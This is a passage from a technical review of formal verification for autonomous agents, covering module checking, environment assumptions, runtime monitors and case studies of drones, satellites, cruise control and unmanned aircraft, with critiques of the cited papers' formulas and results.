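| Properties | Model checking | Module checking | Module checking for a fixed formula |
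|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE | PSPACE | NLOGSPACE |
| CTL | linear time | EXPTIME | PTIME |
| CTL* | PSPACE | 2EXPTIME | PTIME |
| CTL, every-run properties only | linear time | linear time | NLOGSPACE |
| "possible" and "always possible" | linear time | linear time | PTIME |

PSPACE problems can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the input. EXPTIME problems can take exponential time, and for 2EXPTIME the exponent itself grows exponentially. NLOGSPACE and PTIME problems are much easier, and every PTIME problem can be solved in polynomial time.

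For a CTL formula ψ and a system M, ordinary model checking takes time proportional to |M| × |ψ|, where the bars denote size. Module checking takes time polynomial in |M| × 2^|ψ|. Adding ten symbols to the formula multiplies 2^|ψ| by about a thousand.

The extra computation comes from the number of different trees that environments can produce. Kupferman and Vardi give each state a side branch that the environment may keep or cut, and let these two options stand for "true" and "false". The environments then cover every way of labelling the states, so module checking has to decide whether some labelled tree satisfies a given formula, a problem known to require exponential time.

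Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper conclude in the journal version of *Module checking* (2001) that, for the most commonly used CTL properties, existing tools either already work correctly or need only simple changes.

### Why "eventually" often fails

The proof applies to a property such as "the drone eventually returns" because the property is about every run. But such a property is hard to satisfy in the unrestricted environment, U. Model checkers look for loops, and U can repeat the same unhelpful percepts in a loop forever. If the agent is waiting for a percept, U contains a run in which that percept never arrives.

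A fairness assumption excludes runs of this kind. It typically has the form □♢p, "always eventually p", which means p keeps recurring however long the run goes on. The engineer then checks whether the assumption implies the property on every run.

Choosing a strong enough assumption takes some care. For the corrected drone program, whose mission may never end, assuming □♢fine doesn't help, since the weather can clear after each storm and turn bad again just before the next departure. A stronger assumption works:

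(♢object ∧ ♢□fine) → ♢returned

The drone returns if an object eventually appears and the weather eventually stays fine. In the drone's model, an object stays once it has appeared. The drone needs only a fine spell long enough to complete its return, so the engineer can assume that instead of permanent fine weather, which occurs nowhere on Earth.

Dennis and colleagues use similar assumptions for a satellite that must take up a position in a formation. Assuming that planning succeeds, they prove that the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster. To rule out the second outcome, they assume that switching fuel lines eventually fixes a thruster and that a break never leads the satellite to abort its manoeuvre. The last assumption is questionable because the satellite's own program decides when to abort, so the assumption excludes some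 of the agent's behaviour as well as some environments.

If a "never" property fails in U, adding fairness assumptions won't make it hold. A collision, for example, happens after finitely many steps, and the environment can still behave fairly afterwards. For a similar reason, no finite record of a real mission can prove that a fairness assumption was false, so engineers who want to monitor these assumptions during missions need versions with deadlines.

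### False alarms

Even a "never" property can fail in U merely because U includes percepts that the real environment would never produce. Such a failure is a false alarm, which Dennis and colleagues call a "false negative" in related methods. The engineer has to decide whether the counterexample's sequence of percepts could really happen.

It is easy to rule out inputs that an agent could actually receive. A wall can't disappear and come back within a second, but a faulty rangefinder can report that it has, so an assumption that excludes such reports is partly an assumption about the sensor. In the satellite study, checking led the researchers to add plans for cases that might look far-fetched, such as a thruster that breaks again after a successful repair.

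If the sequence really is impossible, the engineer can add an assumption that rules it out, which turns U into a structured environment. The drone's δ does this by preventing objects from disappearing. The engineer can instead make the agent handle the impossible case. This may complicate the program, but the proof then doesn't depend on the assumption.

### Assumptions that exclude too much

Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, verify a drone that inspects pylons. They derive their assumptions partly from what they know about the application and partly from counterexamples. The model checker then has to establish

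assumptions → property

on every run. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a run that violates the assumptions counts as a pass.

If the assumptions contradict each other, every run counts as a pass and the proof is vacuous. Suppose an engineer assumes that an object eventually appears, but the model of the test site contains no objects. The model checker will then confirm both that the drone always returns and that it never does.

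Engineers can check whether any run satisfies the assumptions by asking the model checker to prove that the assumptions are false on every run. That proof should fail, and the counterexample will be a run that satisfies them. But one such run is enough to pass this test, even if the assumptions wrongly exclude thousands of others.

For example, Dinh and Holvoet assume that the drone's altitude increases whenever it performs the take-off action. They also explain that a complete check requires numbers with a limited range. Suppose an engineer limits the altitude to 100 metres. If a faulty program orders a take-off at 100 metres, the altitude can't increase. The run therefore violates the assumption and counts as a pass, whatever else the drone does.

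They also assume that the drone's altitude drops to zero only when it carries out the landing action. One property they want to verify is that the drone is at its landing site whenever its altitude is zero. Because the assumption excludes crashes, the result covers only deliberate landings.

### Worst-case probabilities

Suppose the drone has two routes home and a storm will close one of them. The drone tosses a fair coin to choose its route. If the storm closes the northern route with probability q, independently of the coin, the drone gets home with probability

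½ × (1 − q) + ½ × q = ½

The result doesn't depend on q. But if nobody knows how the storm behaves, a model checker has to check every strategy for the environment. The calculation is the same as for the wrapping robot, except that the environment makes the choices. It gives the lowest and highest probabilities of success that any environment strategy can cause.

A strategy may normally depend on the complete current state, including the agent's plans. If the drone tosses its coin before the storm arrives, one strategy closes whichever route the drone has picked. The lowest probability of getting home is then 0, and the highest is 1. The guarantee of "at least 0" is correct but useless, because real storms don't depend on a drone's coin toss. However, 0 would be the right answer if the environment included an intruder who could watch the drone and block its path.

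Putting the storm before the coin toss in the model gives the expected ½. But the storm then can't begin while the drone is on its way, so the change may exclude realistic cases too.

If a property must hold on every run and involves no probabilities, it makes no difference how much the environment's choices can depend on the agent. For example, "the drone always gets home" fails even if the storm's path doesn't depend on the drone's, because the storm may still happen to cross the drone's route. *Module Checking Revisited*, Kupferman and Vardi's 1997 follow-up, proves this in general.

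What the environment can see does make a difference for properties about what remains possible. Kupferman and Vardi require the environment to make the same choice in any two situations that look the same from outside. This leaves fewer environments, so a system can pass more easily, but the check takes more computation because the algorithm has to track all the states that fit what is visible from outside. For CTL, its running time can now grow exponentially with the size of the system as well as the size of the formula.

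### What "all" leaves out

U contains every combination of the declared percepts, and engineers often declare fewer percepts to keep the check manageable. When Dennis and colleagues proved that the satellite recovers from a broken thruster, they let only one of its three thrusters break, because including the others made the automaton too large. They also included only messages that the other satellites' programs can send, so their results don't cover corrupted messages or messages from an unknown agent. They state both restrictions.

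Another gap is the link from sensor to percept, which the rescue example covered by assuming correct sensors. Dinh and Holvoet include part of this link in their check. Their drone has 16 components called monitors, which turn readings into statements; one turns the battery level into "ok", "low" or "critical". Because the monitors are part of the checked model, a wrong threshold can show up as a counterexample, and engineers can state assumptions about the battery level itself. The algorithms that locate the drone and detect obstacles are not part of the model.

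If the model includes numbers that can take infinitely many values, the model checker searches only for counterexamples up to a certain length and may miss longer ones. Rounding the numbers to a limited range of whole numbers makes a complete check possible but changes the model. In this model, the drone has visited an inspection point when its distance from that point is exactly 0. This makes sense for distances in whole metres, but an unrounded distance might never be exactly 0.

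### Maps of unknown size

Dennis and colleagues checked the rescue robot's search on a 3 × 3 grid. The result doesn't cover a 4 × 4 grid, and a rescue team won't know the size of the building in advance.

Checking the unrestricted environment U can help if the agent has a fixed number of states and the property mentions only its percepts, beliefs and actions. For instance, if U can report "wall" or "no wall" at every step, it includes every run the robot could have on a map of any size. If the robot never drives forward in U when it perceives a wall, then it never does so on any map. But whether the robot visits every square depends on the map itself, so this property must be checked over infinitely many maps, which researchers call parameterised verification.

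In *Parameterised Verification of Autonomous Mobile-Agents in Static but Unknown Environments*, Rubin (2015) treats a map as a graph, a set of places joined by labelled connections. A robot is a program with finitely many states that moves along the connections and tests its surroundings. Rubin asks whether given robots complete their task on every graph in a class.

No algorithm can answer this for every robot on rectangular grids, even if there is only one robot and its task is never to halt. The proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer that stores two whole numbers and can add 1 to either, subtract 1 from either or test whether either is zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will halt.

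A robot can imitate the machine by using its own position (x, y) as the two numbers. It moves one square east to add 1 to x and one square north to add 1 to y. x is zero at the western edge, and y is zero at the southern edge. If the robot needs to move past the northern or eastern edge, it gives up without entering its halting state.

If the machine halts, its numbers never exceed some limit, so the robot halts on any grid larger than that limit. If the machine never halts, the robot halts on no grid. An algorithm that could check robots on all grids would therefore decide whether two-counter machines halt, which no algorithm can do. The same problem arises with two robots on a line, because each robot's position can store one number.

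The result rules out only a general method that works for every robot. Some robots can still be verified. For example, a robot that walks east until it reaches a wall and then stops will stop on every finite grid.

Rubin also shows that an algorithm does exist for one robot on some simpler classes of graphs, including all lines, all rings and all trees. The algorithm translates the robot and its task into a logical formula, then uses a known method to decide whether the formula is true of every graph in the class.

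Grids become manageable if the robots can't count their steps. Aminof, Murano and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Parameterised Grid-Environments*, compare this to finding your way around Manhattan with a rough map. You can walk east until you reach a landmark without knowing how far away it is. Their algorithm works for grids of any size and for several agents, which may also leave markers behind, under two conditions:

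- the number of obstacles has a fixed limit;
- agents move relative to other things, as in "go east until you are past this wall", and never by an exact distance.

The problem is then in PSPACE, the same class as ordinary LTL model checking. It is PSPACE-hard even for one agent without obstacles or markers. If either condition is dropped, no general algorithm exists. With exact steps, the two-counter construction works even on an empty grid.

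The rescue robot doesn't meet the second condition because it moves to squares by their coordinates, so this algorithm can't check its program as written. Dinh and Holvoet also criticise grids and graphs as crude models of real surroundings, which raises doubts about whether the results will hold after deployment.

"Every environment" means something different in these two papers than it does for the patrol drone. Rubin, like Aminof and colleagues, allows infinitely many maps, but each map stays fixed while the robots move, so a corridor cannot collapse during the search. The drone's environment can change at every step, though only in the few ways its designers listed.

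## What does each method cost, and how can the cost be cut?

The satellite study let only one of three thrusters break because a fuller check would have been too large. Computing time and memory are the most visible demands of checking an agent, but engineers also have to write the properties and a model of the environment, and someone has to read each failure and decide whether the agent is at fault. Reducing one of these demands often increases another.

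### How the number of cases grows

With k true-or-false percepts, an unrestricted environment can supply 2^(kn) different input sequences over n steps. Four percepts and ten steps give 2^40 sequences, or about 1.1 × 10^12. A computer that tried one sequence every millisecond would need about 35 years to try them all.

A model checker explores far fewer cases because it explores each state only once. Suppose the agent's beliefs, goals and half-finished plans can have M different configurations. A state combines one configuration with one set of percepts, so there are at most M × 2^k states. If the agent has no choices of its own, each state leads to at most 2^k others, so there are at most M × 4^k transitions. These limits don't depend on the length of the run. With M = 300 and k = 4, there are at most 4,800 states and 76,800 transitions.

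The cost still depends heavily on the number of percepts. A fifth percept would double the maximum number of states and quadruple the maximum number of transitions. M may also grow, because the agent usually stores the new percept as a belief.

In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster measured this kind of growth with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). Their program controls an unmanned aircraft that asks air traffic control for clearance, takes off, avoids other aircraft and lands. They extended it three times by adding interactions with the environment at the start.

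| Program | States | Time to generate the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 3 seconds |
| First extension | 98 | 6 seconds |
| Second extension | 200 | 10 seconds |
| Third extension | 408 | 19 seconds |

The time is roughly proportional to the number of states, which about doubles with each extension. If the pattern continued, ten more extensions would raise the time from 19 seconds to more than five hours.

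### Cruise control with and without assumptions

Engineers can reduce the number of states by ruling out percepts they don't expect, which turns the unrestricted environment into a structured one. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, measured the saving on a cruise control agent with four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. In plain language, its program is:

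```
wants to reach the limit, safe, no pedal pressed:  accelerate
wants to reach the limit, otherwise:               wait
reaches the limit, safe, no pedal pressed:         hold this speed
drops below the limit:                             want to reach it again
no longer safe, driver not braking:                brake
driver accelerates, safe, driver not braking:      accelerate
driver brakes:                                     brake
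```

The property is

□(B safe → □♢(B safe ∨ B braking))

Once the car has believed that it is safe, it must keep returning to the belief that it is either safe or braking, so it can't stay in danger forever without braking. This requirement doesn't apply to runs in which the car never believes it is safe, because the agent brakes by itself only when it loses that belief.

Ferrando and colleagues made two assumptions about the driver:

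- the driver never presses both pedals at once;
- the driver accelerates only when it is safe.

These leave ten of the 16 combinations of percepts. If the driver is not accelerating, the other three percepts can take any of their eight combinations. If the driver is accelerating, it must be safe and the driver can't be braking, so only the speed-limit percept can vary.

| Environment | States | Time |
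|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Structured | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The property holds in both environments. The two assumptions cut the number of states by about two thirds and the time by about three quarters. Over ten steps, they reduce the number of input sequences from 1.1 × 10^12 to 10^10, a factor of 110. The number of states fell by a much smaller factor because the model checker was already merging most of those sequences.

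The formula that defines the permitted combinations is stricter than the description in words. As printed, it requires the driver to press exactly one pedal at all times and to accelerate whenever it is safe. The agent would then never accelerate by itself, since it does so only when neither pedal is pressed. This is probably a misprint, because a later version of the study has a weaker formula. But a small mistake like this in an assumption could easily leave most of an agent's behaviour unchecked.

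The same group published the experiment three times. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) is a shorter paper with the same two assumptions. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) is the longest version. It keeps the assumption about accelerating only when safe but replaces the one about the pedals.

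| Version | Unrestricted | Structured | Share of states left | Share of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short 2018 paper | 949 states, 18 min 55 s | 355 states, 4 min 45 s | 37% | 25% |
| Full 2018 paper | 4,906 states, 32 min 17 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s | 34% | 26% |
| 2021 paper | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s | 40% | 38% |

The proportional savings are fairly similar, but the absolute times differ. The 2021 check explored the most states in the least time, so a figure such as "32 minutes" depends as much on the computer and the software version as on the agent.

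The replacement assumption in 2021 is hard to defend because it excludes ordinary successful driving. Under this assumption, the car can reach the speed limit only if the driver has accelerated at some point beforehand, but this agent is meant to reach the limit by itself.

### Watching for broken assumptions

Ferrando and colleagues also made a version of the agent that never overrides the driver, so the car accelerates whenever the driver does, even when it is unsafe. This version fails the check in the unrestricted environment because the driver can keep accelerating in danger, and the car then never brakes. It passes in the structured environment, where the driver never accelerates in danger.

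When the researchers connected this agent to a motorway simulator, they could make the car crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The proof was correct, but it relied on an assumption that a real driver could easily break.

Their remedy is runtime verification with a program called a monitor. Engineers write the assumptions once, as a trace expression, which describes the sequences of events that the assumptions allow. Software turns this expression into both the Java environment for AJPF and the monitor. The monitor receives every action and every change in the percepts, and reports an error as soon as an event doesn't fit the expression. In the simulator, it immediately reported the driver's unsafe acceleration.

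If the monitor detects a violated assumption during testing, engineers can correct the assumption and repeat the model checking. After deployment, the system could hand control to a person or switch to a safe mode, but somebody has to design that response because the monitor only detects the violation. A person may not have time to take over if a car is accelerating towards an obstacle.

Monitoring itself takes little computation. In the 2021 experiments, Ferrando and colleagues found that the cruise control monitor took about half a millisecond per event. This time did not grow over sequences of up to about 500 events, and memory use hardly changed.

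The monitor has access to percepts but not to actual road conditions. If a faulty sensor reports that it is safe to accelerate when it isn't, the driver's acceleration fits the assumptions and the monitor reports nothing. Conversely, Ferrando and colleagues point out that a driver who presses both pedals breaks an assumption without necessarily causing any danger. They left the task of distinguishing dangerous violations from harmless ones to later work.

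A structured environment therefore moves some of the human work from before deployment to afterwards. Engineers have fewer false alarms from the model checker to judge, but they may have to judge alarms from the monitor instead. For the altered cruise control, two requirements conflict, because the driver can't always have final control if the car must also brake in danger. Assuming that drivers behave sensibly hides this conflict, and judging either kind of alarm doesn't resolve it, so someone has to decide which requirement takes priority.

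### When the full check runs out of memory

The assumptions saved 24 minutes in verifying the cruise control. They also made it possible to complete the verification of an agent that controls a simulated version of the Mars rover Curiosity. The agent drives the rover between four points, raises and lowers a mast with a camera, and moves an arm. It has eight percepts, which give 256 combinations at each step. AJPF ran out of memory in the unrestricted environment on a computer with 16 GB, but with nine assumptions it finished in 51 seconds, after exploring 10,438 states.

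Trace expressions are hard for people to read and write, so by 2021 the group had designed a language closer to English for stating assumptions. It has three types of statement, shown here with examples in simplified wording:

```
when:    when the mast is open, it is not closed
before:  the wheels are ready before any movement is complete
cause:   the action "open mast" causes the percept "mast open"
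```

The "when" example seems safe enough, since a mast can't be open and closed at once. The "cause" example assumes that the mast motor never fails. To test the monitor, the researchers made the mast fail to open in the simulator. The monitor reported an error only when the agent gave its next command, to turn the wheels, because until then the percept "mast open" could have been late.

Better notation reduces the work of writing assumptions, but engineers still have to think of them. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more careful design and more manual work than an existing tool that automatically generates environments for Java programs. However, they can apply their method to systems that have no such tool.

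### Keeping the agent small

Another way to reduce computation is to give the agent less to do. Michael Fisher, who helped develop AJPF, describes this approach in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*. He expects people to be able to follow an agent's high-level rules even when there are many of them, but says the proof methods don't scale as well. Verifying very large agents is therefore likely to be infeasible, so he tries to keep the agent as small as possible. In his systems, separate modules work out possible plans, and the agent only chooses between them.

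The robot in the nuclear store takes this furthest, with an agent that has a single plan. But the proof no longer covers any task that engineers move out of the agent, such as driving in that robot. A small agent is worthwhile if it can prevent the worst outcomes by itself, for example by issuing a stop command, which is often enough, but not if the dangerous decisions have moved to a module that nobody checks.

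### Checking components separately

Compositional verification can reduce the number of states to explore by checking each agent separately. If two agents have 5,000 states each, the combined system can have up to 25 million, because any state of one may coincide with any state of the other. Checking the agents separately means exploring only 10,000 states, plus any extra states that arise because each check has to allow for any message from the other agent. Engineers then have to prove that the separate results together imply a result about the whole system.

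Dennis describes an example with a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. AJPF checked the agent's program without any timing. A second model checker, UPPAAL, which handles deadlines, checked the timing with a much simpler model of the agent. The researchers proved that results of these two kinds can be combined. The individual results were:

- **AJPF:** if a vehicle that wants to join never believes it has received the leader's confirmation, it never starts to join.
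- **UPPAAL:** if a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicle behind the gap has already increased its distance from the one in front.

Dennis's conclusion that a vehicle never starts to join unless there is space doesn't quite follow from the results as worded. A vehicle that starts to join and gets its confirmation a minute later satisfies the AJPF property, because it eventually believes it has received confirmation. The property should require the vehicle to believe it has confirmation before it starts to join. The conclusion also depends on this belief being true, since the UPPAAL result is about agreements that vehicles actually receive.

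For a search-and-rescue rover, the researchers wrote a contract for each component. A contract states what a component assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output. The proof then links the components in a chain:

1. If the battery is too low for the current route, the agent that carries out plans asks for a recharge.
2. The agent that picks destinations sets the charger as the target.
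3. Every route from the route planner contains the current target.
4. The first agent instructs the rover to follow the route to the charger.

The agents and the planner are different kinds of software, so the researchers checked the agents with AJPF and a model of the planner's algorithm with Event-B. These separate checks don't fully verify the whole system, because the contract of the agent that picks destinations covers any set of positions, but AJPF checked it only for particular positions written into the environment.

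Dennis gives no times for these proofs, so the 25 million states above only illustrate the possible saving. The extra work is clearer, since someone has to write the contracts, keep the simplified agent model consistent with the program, and prove that the pieces fit together. Both gaps described here come from this last task, which a single check of the whole system would have avoided.

### Why checking the program itself is slow

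According to Dennis and colleagues, AJPF typically takes minutes or hours to verify a program, and days in extreme cases. The cruise control check took about 0.4 seconds per state. AJPF finds each next state by executing the Java code of the interpreter that runs the agent, and a single agent step can involve a lot of that code. The code runs on a special virtual machine, which is itself a Java program running on an ordinary virtual machine.

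Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, call this slowness a "significant bottleneck". The developers of AJPF use the same phrase, but they accept the slowness for two reasons. Programmers don't have to write a separate model of the agent, and the result applies to the program that will run, which makes it better evidence for a certifying authority. The first reason means using more computer time to save people's time, which is usually worthwhile if the check finishes overnight, but less so while programmers are still changing the agent several times a day.

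### Moving the model to a faster checker

Dennis and colleagues tried to reduce the delay by using AJPF only to build the model and checking the property with Spin, the older model checker for which Bordini and colleagues had translated AgentSpeak. They tested six properties of increasing complexity on an agent that assigns positions to four satellites and waits for their replies.

| Property | AJPF alone | AJPF builds the model | Spin checks the property |
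|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 2 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| 4 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 6 | failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

Using Spin is barely faster for a single property, because nearly all the time goes into building the model. It saves time when one model is reused for several properties, as the model for property 6 can be, since it records every statement that the other five mention. If Spin took about as long on this model as on the separate ones, checking the first five properties would take about 23 minutes in total, compared with 80 minutes for AJPF alone. Spin also checked property 6, while AJPF crashed when turning that property into an automaton.

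This approach has drawbacks. When AJPF checks an "eventually" property by itself, it can stop following a run as soon as the required event happens, but a model built for later use must include the rest of the run too. A certifying authority may also want evidence that both Spin and AJPF are reliable, and Dennis and colleagues warn that such evidence can be very expensive.

Izzo and colleagues avoid executing the Java program by using a simpler type of agent, with a program that a script can translate directly into the language of PRISM, the probabilistic model checker. Their agent treats goals as ordinary beliefs. It handles all new events in the same cycle and advances all its intentions together, so the model doesn't have to cover the different orders in which these steps could happen. The only choice left open is which plan to use when several have the same trigger.

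Their example is an unmanned boat that searches an area for mines, controlled by an agent with ten plans and four percepts. PRISM took 38 seconds to build a model with 270,268 states and 1.9 seconds to calculate that the boat has a probability of at least 0.6357 of completing its mission within 100 steps. The cruise control check took almost fifty times as long, although it involved only a fiftieth as many states.

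That comparison makes PRISM look better than it is, because the programs, computers and definitions of a state all differ. The result also depends on the translation being correct. Izzo and colleagues proved that a suitable probabilistic model of such an agent always exists, but this doesn't prove that their script produces the right one. Engineers also have to supply probabilities for percepts and the results of actions, which AJPF's yes-or-no checks don't need.

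AJPF is too slow to help an agent choose between plans during a mission, but PRISM can answer many further questions in seconds once it has built the model. Izzo and colleagues propose that the agent use PRISM during the mission to pick the plan with the best chance of success.

### How the cost of simulation compares

The computing time for a simulation test is roughly

number of runs × time per run ÷ number of computers

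The runs are independent, so a thousand computers finish them almost a thousand times faster. If each run takes a minute, the 3 million runs for a failure bound of one in a million would take 5.7 years on one computer and about two days on a thousand. More detailed physics makes each run slower, so Koren and colleagues first ran their search in a faster, less detailed simulator.

The number of simulation runs needed depends on the accuracy engineers want, not on the number of percepts. An agent with forty percepts needs no more runs than one with four to establish the same bound, whereas the 36 additional percepts could multiply the states in an exhaustive check by 2^36, or about 69 billion. Rare failures are harder for random simulation, which needs about ten times as many runs to find a failure that is ten times rarer. For a model checker, a rare event such as a storm that begins between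 two instructions is one more state to check.

Simulation can also take a lot of labour, since someone has to build the simulator and scenario generator, but its failures are often easier to judge. After the simulated motorway crash, an engineer can replay the run and see the car, the road and the driver's actions. A counterexample from an unrestricted environment is a list of percepts and program states, and the engineer has to work out whether it could happen on a real drive.

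## What did the methods find when applied to the same system?

The effort a method takes should be weighed against the faults it finds. A few research groups have applied several methods to the same system, so we can compare the faults each method found and missed.

### A satellite that had already passed its tests

Dennis and colleagues wrote their satellite agent for a project on satellite control, without verification in mind. In the project, several satellites move into a formation such as a line or a square. Each satellite has thrusters on three axes, and each thruster has a spare fuel line in case the first one ruptures. A separate program monitors the fuel pressure and gives the agent the percept "broken" if the pressure falls too low. The agent then switches to the spare line. If the spare line fails too, the agent aborts the manoeuvre.

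The researchers tested the system in simulation, where a program they called a "gremlin" caused hardware failures at specified points. They also tested it on physical satellites in a laboratory, where they could push a satellite off course by hand. Once the system worked, they checked the agent with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF).

The check exposed two situations that the agent's plans did not cover. A thruster could break again after a repair, or a satellite could abort its manoeuvre and then detect that a thruster had just broken. Dennis and colleagues added plans for both.

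The tests could miss such cases because the gremlin breaks a thruster only when told to, and someone would have had to think of breaking the same thruster twice. AJPF, by contrast, tries the percept "broken" after every action the agent takes.

The repeated failure is also fairly realistic, because a fuel line that builds up pressure a little too slowly is enough to cause it. After the agent switches fuel lines, the monitoring program waits a while and then withdraws the percept "broken". If the pressure is still low at the next reading, the program reports the thruster as broken again. The failure after an abort is probably less serious, because a satellite that aborts switches off its thrusters anyway.

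With the new plans, the agent passed checks under the following assumptions.

| What the agent eventually believes | Assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is holding its position (no thruster can break) | it gets a plan when it asks for one, and carrying out the plan takes it there | 33 | 10 s |
| It is holding its position or has a broken thruster (any thruster can break) | planning succeeds | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
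| It is holding its position (one thruster can break) | planning and carrying out the plan succeed, switching fuel lines cures the thruster, and a break never leads to an abort | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The satellites are in a line (leader agent) | every satellite replies | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The satellites are in a line after forming a square (leader agent) | every satellite replies | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

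The laboratory tests can determine whether carrying out a plan takes a satellite to its position, at least for the disturbances that people try, but AJPF can't. Neither kind of evidence replaces the other here. The checks on the leader also leave out thruster failures to save computing time, so no proof covers a satellite that loses a thruster while the group changes formation.

The leader assigns the positions, and it could by mistake send one satellite to two positions at once. Dennis and colleagues report that the leader passed a check for this, but the printed formula is too weak. With "left", "middle" and "right" standing for the positions the leader has assigned to one satellite, it reads

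□B left → ¬(B middle ∧ B right)

The formula forbids only the combination of "middle" and "right", so a leader that assigned the satellite to both "left" and "middle" would satisfy it. The formula should have "or" instead of "and". The matching formula, about two satellites in the same position, has "or", so the "and" may be a misprint.

### A safe distance and a safe decision

In the same paper, Dennis and colleagues combined model checking with an existing proof about the motion of cars. Loos, Platzer and Nistor had proved that a car avoids hitting the one in front if it accelerates only when the gap is large enough. The condition for a large enough gap follows from the equations of motion:

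x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

Here x_f and v_f are the position and speed of the following car, and x_l and v_l are those of the leading car. The following car can accelerate at up to A for a reaction time ε and then brakes at b or harder. The leading car brakes no harder than B. The left side is the furthest point where the following car could stop, and the right side is the nearest point where the leading car could stop.

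Dennis and colleagues print this condition without the term εv_f, which is the distance the following car covers at its current speed before it reacts. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with A = 2 and b = B = 6 metres per second squared and ε = 0.5 seconds, the full condition requires a gap of more than 20 metres, while the printed one allows a gap of 34 centimetres. The omission is probably a misprint, but it shows what each method can detect.

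AJPF established that the agent accelerates only if it believes it is safe:

□(A accelerate → B safe)

In this check, "safe" is an unrestricted percept, so AJPF would report the same pass even if the software used the wrong condition to calculate it. The proof about motion covers the condition but not the agent's program. Dennis and colleagues also tested the agent in a simple simulation that moved the cars and calculated the safe distance. Such a simulation could expose the wrong condition as soon as the leading car braked hard.

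### The Rules of the Air

*Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2012) checked an agent for an unmanned aircraft and compared the results with those from a flight simulator. The group published a longer study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, in 2014.

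Their agent, called the Executive, makes the decisions a pilot would make, such as when to ask for permission to taxi and when to avoid another aircraft. A route planner and a flight control system do the rest. British guidelines required unmanned aircraft to behave equivalently to manned ones, so the researchers based their requirements on what pilots have to do.

The 2014 study lists 23 properties. Eight come from the Rules of the Air, the official regulations for flying. The other fifteen concern airmanship, meaning what people expect of a competent pilot even where no written rule requires it. The researchers based these requirements on interviews with experts. Some examples in plain language:

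| Source | Requirement | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Air | when two aircraft approach head-on, each turns right | if the Executive believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in the "emergency avoid" phase |
| Rules of the Air | no taxiing without permission | if it believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance |
| Airmanship | pay attention to air traffic control | it keeps checking the radio for messages |
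| Airmanship | check the fuel before taxiing | when it orders the taxi route, it has a belief about the fuel level |

The property about head-on encounters doesn't include turning right. The route planner chooses the direction, and the proof assumes it chooses correctly. Two other collision-avoidance rules have the same formula.

A formula can also be stricter than its rule. One rule forbids an aircraft to begin a flight if it can't contact its destination by radio and the forecast there is bad. Under the formula, an aircraft waiting in these conditions must stay where it is forever. It would violate the formula by taking off after the forecast improved, even though the rule allows this.

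### Sensor alerts or distances in feet

Webster and colleagues checked most of these properties with what they call an implicit model of the environment. It contains the messages the Executive can receive, such as an intruder alert, but no positions or speeds. The 2013 method uses this approach.

One of the rules requires the aircraft to stay at least 500 feet from others. An implicit model contains no distances, so it can show only that the Executive responds to an alert about a possible violation. To check the distance itself, the researchers built an explicit model with the aircraft's heading, speed, latitude and longitude. They also reduced the Executive to the plans it needs to avoid another aircraft.

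In this model, an intruder approaches head-on and never changes course. When it comes within 20,000 feet, the sensor alerts the Executive, which orders the avoidance manoeuvre. The property is that the Executive never believes the separation is unsafe, a belief it forms exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet.

At first the model had only one run. Webster and colleagues concede that checking it looks like testing, but argue that model checking offers more, because it examines every step against a formal property and returns a trace if the property fails. This argument is weak, because a simulator with an automatic checker can do the same. The check became more useful when they varied the sensor's range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. AJPF then covered 1,001 ranges, and the property held for all of them.

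More physical detail can make a check less general. If no aircraft in an explicit model approaches head-on, the sensor never sends an alert, and the model checker never explores the Executive's response. An implicit model represents the alert as either true or false, so the check covers the Executive's behaviour both with and without an alert. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

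### What the flight simulator corrected

The researchers compared the explicit model with a detailed flight simulator, with the sensor's range set to 20,000 feet in the model.

| Source | Smallest distance between the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Explicit model, original version | 1,129 feet |
| Explicit model, corrected version | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

In the original model, the aircraft changed its heading by 10.6 degrees instantly. In the flight simulator, it turned at 0.83 degrees per second, so the same turn took about 13 seconds. Adding this turn rate to the model removed most of the difference. The researchers suggest that part of the remaining 109 feet may come from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn. They then repeated the check for all the sensor ranges, and the property still held.

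Model checking alone would not have revealed this error, because AJPF does not check the model's physics. The error was also dangerous, because the model placed the aircraft further apart than the simulator did. Even the corrected model could show a separation of 500 feet when the simulator would show only about 390. Engineers could allow for this by requiring 609 feet in the model.

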